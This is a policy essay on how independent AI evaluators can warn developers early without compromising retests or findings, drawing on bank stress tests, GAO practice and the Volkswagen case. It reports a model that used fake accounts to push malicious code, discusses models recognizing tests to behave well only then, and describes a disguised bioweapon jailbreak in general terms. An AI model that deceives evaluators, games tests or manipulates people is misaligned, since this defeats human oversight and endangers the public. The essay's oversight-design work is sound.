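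A developer can learn what a safety test measures from an evaluator's early feedback, and a model trained on the disclosed cases might learn it too. The model could then recognize new prompts that test for the same thing and behave well only on those. Nobody has shown that feedback from an outside review has had this effect, but the effect would be hard to distinguish from a real repair.

In a July 2026 test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models had better training or had recognized the test. Evaluators can make retests harder to recognize by building them from realistic tasks, ideally ones that resemble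 records of actual use, but a capable model may still recognize them.

### What the Federal Reserve disclosed about its stress tests

Bank regulators have argued for years over how much of a test to reveal. In its annual stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. Since 2020, the result has helped determine how much capital each bank must hold.

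The calculation starts with the bank's ratio of high-quality capital to risk-weighted assets. Suppose the ratio starts at 13 percent and falls to 10 percent at the worst point of the imaginary recession, and the bank plans a year of dividends worth half a percentage point. The bank must then hold a buffer of 3.5 percent on top of the ordinary minimum. A small change in the Federal Reserve's loss estimate can add billions of dollars to the capital a large bank must hold.

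For most of the stress test's history, banks knew part of what it would contain. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) reports that the agency announced each year's scenarios by mid-February and had published its general approach to designing them, along with some information about its models. But the public could not comment on the scenarios before the agency finalized them, and banks could not see the full equations used to estimate losses under each scenario.

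In a 2017 proposal, the Federal Reserve explained why it withheld its full stress-test models from banks. A bank with the full models could run them repeatedly and adjust its business until the projected losses fell, without reducing its real risk. Suppose two kinds of loan are equally dangerous, but the model projects losses of 8 percent on one and 5 percent on the other. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second cuts its projected losses by $300 million without becoming any safer. If every bank does this, they will all own the same kinds of loans, and one shock could hurt them all. The agency also feared that banks would copy its models instead of developing their own, and so would all overlook the same risks.

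Disclosure also makes a test harder to keep current if officials must publish and defend every change before making it. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published an earlier stress test in full as a regulation. In a 2015 paper, Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found that the regulator left the model unchanged while the rule was in force, and that its house-price scenario was too mild. The main fault was an outdated model rather than gaming. The government had to take over both companies in 2008.

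The case for disclosure rests partly on fairness. Banks had to hold capital based on equations they could not inspect or challenge, and the requirement could jump from year to year for reasons they did not understand. The Federal Reserve argued in 2025 that openness would help banks plan and lend. Bowman also expected better market discipline and a more effective test (Hintze, 2026, *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'*). Publishing a model also lets outside experts find mistakes in it.

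Legal pressure also mattered. The Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would make the test more transparent, and banking groups sued it that month. *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Bowman's complaint that the agency had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". The Federal Reserve then proposed to publish thorough documentation, and its staff memo (2025) lists equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions, limitations and the reasons for each choice.

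On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes to its stress tests. It will ask for comment each year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models, and will average each bank's results over two years. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the vote was 6 to 1. The Federal Reserve expects the yearly swings in capital requirements to fall by about half, without materially changing their overall level.

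Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who voted against the stress test changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and, with it, the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the agency should stop using an increasingly hollow exercise to set capital requirements and instead use stress tests to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Both objections appear in 鲍's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The final rule contains one safeguard against gaming. Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks, and the larger loss will count.

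It is too early to know who is right. In the June 2026 stress test, large banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, after the Federal Reserve had published the scenarios and models for comment (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). Gaming could explain the smaller fall, but so could stronger banks, a milder scenario or revised models. The banks had less reason than usual to game this test, because the Federal Reserve had already frozen their capital requirements until 2027 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

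AI evaluators can accept the banks' argument about fairness without publishing their test prompts. A developer should know what kinds of behavior count as a failure and how bad a result has to be before it matters. An AI evaluator can publish that standard without revealing the test, which the Federal Reserve cannot easily do because its equations are both the standard and the test. A developer would have a stronger claim to see more if a result could block a release, as a stress test can limit a bank's dividends.

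In Tarullo's account of bank supervision, capital ratios are only a proxy for the risk of failure, so supervisors look for activities that satisfy the rules but defeat their limits on risk. A safety test score is also a proxy, which suggests that once a standard is public, an evaluator should ask how a developer improved its score as well as by how much.

### What an evaluator can share

Different kinds of feedback damage a retest to very different degrees.

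| What the evaluator shares | How it helps the developer | Risk to the retest |
|---|---|---|
| The type of failure and its severity | Shows which team should act and how urgently | Low |
| The failure rate, with its interval | Shows how common the problem is | Low at first, higher with each new score |
| A few complete examples | Lets engineers reproduce the failure and look for its cause | Low if the evaluator stops using those examples |
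| Detailed scoring rules | Helps engineers spot a scoring mistake | Moderate, since the developer can train for the score |
| Every prompt that failed | Lets engineers repair each case | High |

The first three usually give the developer enough to start work on a broad fault in a model's behavior. In the earlier example, the evaluator could have disclosed 10 prompts instead of 200 and kept 390 for the retest. With the same 15 percent failure rate, the interval would have narrowed to about 11.5 to 18.5 percent. The developer would also have had more reason to look for a general cause, because fixing the model's responses to just those 10 prompts would barely have changed its score.

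Evaluators often test a model on the developer's own computers, which may record every prompt. For the retest to remain held out, either the developer must agree not to read or train on those records, or the evaluator must write new prompts. The retest should also include harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones. Otherwise a developer could pass by making the model refuse every question about biology.

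Feedback is harder to act on when the evaluator holds back details. Suppose an evaluator says only that a model sometimes gives serious help with disguised requests about biological weapons. The engineers may spend days failing to reproduce the problem, or tighten a filter until it blocks medical students' questions. They also can't challenge the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator has marked a harmless textbook answer as dangerous, the developer's biologists might notice at once, but only if they see the answer.

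The evaluator should fully disclose a particular software flaw or a single jailbreak, because these are worth fixing for their own sake and the evaluator can afterwards search for variants the developer hasn't seen. OpenAI could repair the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a business day because it knew exactly what CAISI had found. The evaluator should also fully disclose any weakness that could cause serious harm while the developer is already using the model internally. Full disclosure may spoil that part of the test, but leaving the weakness open is much worse than having to write new prompts.

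## Rules for warning developers early without negotiating the findings

An evaluator can tell a developer about a weakness within hours of finding it and still decide alone how to report it. This is easier if both sides agree beforehand who will say what, and by when, because once there is an alarming result, any argument about procedure is also an argument about that result.

Simple rules would guard against most of the failures at Silicon Valley Bank, in the aducanumab review and in repeated safety testing. Most of these rules already exist in auditing, banking or drug regulation, but researchers have tested few of them.

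### Publish the standard before testing

The evaluator should publish what counts as a failure, how it rates severity and how bad a result must be to matter. This keeps the evaluator from holding a developer it distrusts to a stricter standard, and the developer from arguing afterward that a high failure rate was always acceptable. The downside is that developers will train for whatever the evaluator publishes. Canada's AI safety institute suggests a sensible compromise in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the UK AI Security Institute summarizes. It says evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method but hold back dangerous datasets and insights into jailbreaks, which could help attackers or end up in training data.

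A harder objection is that nobody may know what the standard should be. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies rarely make claims about it that anyone can easily check. This is less of a problem for safeguards, since an evaluator can at least count the hours an expert needs to break them. Where no threshold is defensible, the evaluator can still publish who will decide, on what evidence and by what date. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, issued best practices for outside evaluators that could serve as a shared starting point.

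The published standard should include a timetable. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, says developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. That flexibility helps developers but leaves evaluators without a fixed date from which to count a deadline.

### Report severe hazards at once, and keep a log

If a weakness could cause serious harm before the review ends, the evaluator should tell the developer the same day, with enough detail to fix it. Without this rule, evaluators may withhold a dangerous result to keep their report orderly. After prompt notice, OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day. Same-day warnings can cause false alarms and spoil test material, so the evaluator should define "serious harm" narrowly.

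Drug trials have a similar rule, although there the company gives the warning. A company testing a drug in the US must tell the FDA within seven days about any unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and within 15 days about other serious unexpected reactions. Such a report is a warning and not a verdict on the drug, and an evaluator's urgent notice should have the same status.

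The evaluator should log every informal contact with the developer. Two or three lines are enough to record the date, the people involved, what the evaluator disclosed, what the developer argued and any resulting change to a finding. Such a log would have helped investigators of the aducanumab review. It would also show who found a problem first when a developer wants credit for reporting it. The most important entry is the severity rating, which the evaluator should record before calling the developer so that any later change is visible.

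Logging reduces candor somewhat, because engineers may stop thinking aloud if they know someone is writing down what they say. It also doesn't ensure that anyone acts. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, failed despite good records.

### Give the developer a right of reply with a deadline

A factual-accuracy review keeps an evaluator from publishing mistakes, but it can turn into a negotiation or drag on for months. The US and British governments have long experience with the benefits and the risks.

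The Government Accountability Office (GAO) sends a draft of each report to the federal agency it has audited. The agency usually gets between seven and 30 days to comment. By law the GAO can allow longer only if the agency shows that more time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate, and the GAO can't delay a report because comments are late. The final report normally includes the agency's letter and the GAO's response. If the comments led the GAO to change a finding significantly, it must tell readers what changed and why.

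The GAO resembles an AI evaluator more closely than a bank examiner does because it cannot order an agency to do anything, though it has a legal right to agencies' records. It publishes the status of each recommendation, and agencies have typically carried out about three-quarters of them within four years. That rate is encouraging but not conclusive, because the GAO itself judges whether an agency has complied, its auditors may favor recommendations that agencies will accept, and agencies depend on Congress for their budgets.

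British inquiries often show people the criticism they plan to publish and consider their replies first. The practice is called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court over a critical 1971 report by government inspectors. The Court of Appeal ruled against him, holding that the inspectors had to put the substance of the allegations to him but not their tentative conclusions. Many inquiries chose to share their planned criticism anyway. Under the rules for inquiries held under the Inquiries Act 2005, an inquiry now may not significantly criticise anyone who has not received a warning letter and a reasonable chance to respond.

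Critics blame Maxwellisation for long delays. The official inquiry into the Iraq War finished its public hearings in February 2011, was still waiting for the last replies in August 2015 and published in July 2016. Maxwellisation caused only part of this delay, because the inquiry also spent years negotiating with the government over which documents it could publish. The official report on the failure of the bank HBOS appeared in November 2015, seven years after the bank's rescue. Annoyed members of Parliament commissioned a legal review, which concluded in 2016 that the law did not require Maxwellisation in every case.

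The GAO's system works better mainly because the GAO sets a deadline and publishes disagreements instead of trying to resolve them. An AI evaluator with a 30-day review could give the developer two working days to request factual corrections and the removal of dangerous or confidential details. The developer could put objections to the evaluator's judgment in a response printed with the report. If the developer sent nothing, the evaluator would still publish on time.

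Two sets of terms between METR and Anthropic show how much the details matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. Its feedback led the reviewers to clarify some wording and improve their methodology, but they changed no conclusions. They had seen only Anthropic's internal report, so they had little other confidential information to reveal.

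METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), issued the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

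Readers can't check reasoning that rests on redacted evidence, so this arrangement still requires a lot of trust. But it is clearly better than a veto, and better than OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5. A developer may have good reasons to remove a fact, but it should not be able to hide the removal.

### Let a separate team reach the conclusions

Staff who spend weeks on calls with a developer's engineers should not set the final ratings of how serious each weakness is. A separate team that has not met the developer should set them after reading the evidence and the log. This protects against sympathy with the engineers and against the shared authorship that damaged the aducanumab review. But the new team may misunderstand the tests, and adding a layer of review creates another chance to weaken a finding. The team should have a deadline, explain every rating it changes and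 let the testers publish a dissent.

The evidence for this rule is indirect. The best comes from the pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, which showed that reviewers' incentives can change their findings. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, and many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent did according to independent measurements.

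The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them centrally, had their readings rechecked and, in the second year, paid them more for accurate reports. False reports became much rarer, and the factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the worst polluters cutting the most. Some auditing firms worked under the old and new systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest auditors doesn't fully explain the difference.

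The auditors in Gujarat still visited the factories and dealt with their staff. This suggests contact does less harm when the firm neither chooses nor pays its reviewer. However, the state regulator could punish factories that polluted heavily. If an AI evaluator isn't backed by a regulator with that kind of power, the same changes might make its reports more honest without making developers fix more problems.

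Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would be hard in AI because few evaluators can do any one kind of test. Paying evaluators from a central fund and rechecking their work is more practical. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund because many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess. METR relies on donations and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove. A second evaluator could also rerun a random tenth of the tests, and the first would not know which ones.

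Rotating reviewers is a weaker protection against familiarity. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills suggests moving supervisors to a different institution at least every five years. Five years spans many generations of AI models, so an evaluator might change the lead reviewer after every two or three reviews. The alternation between state and federal bank examiners shows that a new reviewer can correct a predecessor's leniency. But each change loses knowledge of the developer, and Silicon Valley Bank's new supervisory team hesitated to contradict a rating that was only a few months old. A new lead reviewer should therefore be free to change an old rating without waiting for new evidence.

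### Retest, publish both results and escalate on a schedule

An evaluator should call a weakness fixed only after the repair passes held-out tests. The drawback is that the evaluator must set those tests aside before testing starts, without knowing which weaknesses will need them.

The final report should print the original finding beside its remediation status, even if the developer has fully fixed the problem. Listing only unresolved problems would hide how dangerous the model was when the evaluator received it and how much the developer's own testers had missed. The status should show whether the evaluator has retested the fix or the developer has only reported it. Some developers will resent seeing a repaired failure in print and may be slower to invite the evaluator back. But evidence from software disclosure deadlines suggests that the prospect of publication also speeds up repairs.

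Automatic escalation addresses the main failure at Silicon Valley Bank, where serious findings stayed open with no deadline for stronger action. Each severity level would have a time limit. For example, the evaluator would take a critical finding still open after ten days to the developer's chief executive and board, unless a named senior official had signed a reason for waiting. The drawback is that evaluators will sometimes escalate a problem that engineers were about to fix.

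Since 1991, American banking law has required regulators to impose stronger restrictions as a bank's capital falls through set levels, and generally to close the bank within 90 days once its capital is critically low. The GAO concluded in 2011 that these automatic triggers had not prevented heavy losses after the financial crisis, because capital often falls only after a bank is already in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital ratios never fell low enough to set off the triggers before it collapsed.

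*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a similar system for AI models that companies use internally. It would combine three measures, including the hours spent attacking a model in tests and a score for how robust its alignment is, so that a rapid increase in capability automatically required stronger safeguards. The proposal correctly treats finding a risk and acting on it as separate problems. But its scores could lag behind the danger, as bank capital did, and developers could train models to score well. A time limit that starts when the evaluator records a finding is cruder but harder to game.

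### What current proposals would add

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, has drawn up a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside assessments. A shared standard is useful because an evaluator that alone refuses to give a developer a veto may lose the work to one that allows it. But a developer can still hire an evaluator that has not adopted AEF-1.

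Developers are also setting their own conditions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It also announces that a METR team now has employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplies the six METR employees with equipment and office space and can still require some redactions. This is more access than almost any outside evaluator has had, but Anthropic can presumably withdraw it.

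The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on California's law, by Ziosi and 12 others, focuses more on what the state needs to check companies' claims. It concludes that California must strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. It also identifies the level of detail in developers' safety frameworks as an important early choice. A detailed framework would let an evaluator point to a specific published promise that the developer had not kept.

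Strict limits on job changes would have significant downsides because the pool of experts is small, as the report's list of contributors shows. Since finishing their work on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so that the people who set the government's hacking standard are not the ones who check models against it. These centers already work for the Defense Department under agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers' money. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish its criteria for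 choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. The plan would add time and expense, but it is practical because the centers already have the staff and secure buildings. It would protect less against political pressure, since the centers depend on the government for their work.

Dario Amodei's plan goes furthest. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for embedded evaluators who would check a company's safety practices and report incidents, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would do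 the testing, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

That process would give developers some protection against an order like the one Anthropic received in June. The power to block would also give an evaluator's early warnings the backing they now lack. But embedded evaluators would have closer contact with developers than anyone else in AI oversight, so they would especially need a separate team to write the conclusions.

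The plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Sacks had made related objections before. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that in September he told Amodei the leading companies could go ahead by themselves and should stop pretending to need permission. In October, he complained that a bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley because it applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

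Sacks seems to be using "capture" in its older sense of rules that protect established firms from competition. That worry is reasonable for licensing, because a large company can hire lawyers and withstand months of delay more easily than a start-up can. A revenue threshold like California's would reduce the problem. The objection is much weaker against logs, comment deadlines and separate teams, because most of their burden falls on evaluators.

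### A 30-day review with a serious failure on day 8

Suppose an evaluator has 30 days to test a new model that the developer's staff already use. Under the published standard, a jailbreak that reliably gets help with biological weapons is critical. To call it fixed, the evaluator must be reasonably confident that fewer than 5 percent of held-out attempts still succeed. On day 8, a tester gets dangerous answers by disguising requests as translation work.

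| Day | What the evaluator tells the developer | What it records | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The timetable, severity scale and contacts | The exact version of the model and its filters | The first part of its material, with the rest set aside |
| 8 | A call the same afternoon, then the full method in writing | A provisional rating of "critical" and 34 successes in 50 attempts, both entered before the call | Whether a second tester can reproduce the jailbreak |
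| 9 | That four of the 34 answers were harmless, as the developer's biologists had argued | A corrected count of 30 in 50, with the reason | The disputed answers, with an outside biologist |
| 16 | That the first fix is too narrow, with the new failure rate but no new prompts | "Partly fixed" | The original 50 requests (1 success) and 100 held-out ones (22 successes) |
| 18 | A notice to the chief executive and board that a critical finding has been open for ten days | The notice and the company's reply | Other parts of the model |
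| 25 | That the second fix is much better | Still "partly fixed" | 100 new held-out requests (4 successes) and 100 harmless biology questions (5 refusals, up from 2) |
| 27 | The conclusions, at an exit meeting, and a draft with two days for corrections | The separate team's reasons and any dissent | Nothing more |
| 30 | The final report | The developer's response | Nothing more |

On day 9 the developer also argues that the rating should be lower because its account monitoring would catch a real attacker. The testers log the argument and offer to test the monitoring, but they don't discuss the final rating. If the monitoring then stopped most of their simulated attacks, the separate team could lower its rating of the remaining risk and cite the result. Repeating the argument in four more meetings would not change the rating. The correction from 34 to 30 is also legitimate, because anyone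 with access to the answers can check the evidence for it.

The second fix lowers the measured failure rate to 4 percent, but with only 100 attempts, the true rate could be almost 10 percent. The separate team therefore reports the weakness as greatly reduced but not shown to be fixed. The developer disagrees in its response. If the developer sends a third fix on day 28, the team mentions it in the report and notes that nobody has retested it.

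The public report gives the date and general nature of the original finding, its "critical" rating, the corrected count, the result of each retest and the developer's response. It lists any redactions and summarizes the log. It leaves out the disguise, the requests and the model's answers.

The early call gave the developer 17 days to attempt two repairs and have both retested. If the developer had first heard of the jailbreak at the exit meeting, it would have had three days and no retest. But the early call also left the evaluator with 250 test requests that it can't safely use again.

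An evaluator with the power to block release could hold the model until a further fix passed. If the evaluator lacks that power, the developer can launch on day 31. The right to publish then has to be in an agreement both sides sign before day 1, because the developer has little reason to grant it after day 8. The notice on day 18 also matters more, since only the company's own leaders can then delay the launch. The evaluator should also send its findings to any government body that can act on them, under terms the developer accepted at the start.

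An evaluator can explain what evidence would change a weakness's status, but it should not trade the status for something else, for example by offering to call the weakness fixed if the company delays its launch by two weeks. That trade will be tempting because the delay might make the public safer that month, but readers would trust every later "fixed" less, and the next developer would ask for the same deal. If the evaluator can neither block a launch nor publish its findings, as is mostly true of CAISI now, these rules will keep its private findings honest but give the developer little reason to act on them.

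### When not to warn the developer

Early warning depends on the developer wanting to find out the truth, and Volkswagen did not want to. In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that some of its diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in official laboratory tests. When American regulators asked about the results, the company blamed technical problems, and in December it began a recall that it said would fix them. California's regulator retested the cars and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesels, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to recognize official tests and reduce pollution only during them. Sharing the findings had given the company 16 months to offer explanations. Regulators got the truth by running their own tests and withholding approval that the company needed.

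An AI evaluator should delay its warning if it has specific evidence that a developer has altered logs, supplied a different model from the one it plans to release or trained on held-out tests. Before warning the developer, it should secure copies of the evidence and, if it can, repeat the test without notice. It should also delay a warning that would identify an employee who reported a problem in confidence. If the evidence implicates only the people who would normally receive the warning, the evaluator can warn the board instead. If it suspects that the model is hiding its behavior, it should avoid sending the details through systems the model can read.

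The evaluator should keep some information private even when the developer is honest, including held-out prompts and the date of an unannounced check. American law goes further for nursing homes and allows fines for anyone who warns a home about a routine inspection. When several developers share a weakness, the evaluator may need to warn them all on the same day so that none can exploit or leak the others' vulnerability.

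An evaluator that dislikes a developer could use these exceptions to avoid the rule, since it can always claim to suspect something. A senior official outside the testing team should approve each delay in writing, stating the evidence and an expiry date, and the developer should eventually see the reasons. Suspicion should almost never delay a warning about a severe hazard. If the developer's staff are already using a model that could cause serious harm, the evaluator should save its evidence and then call the company the same day.
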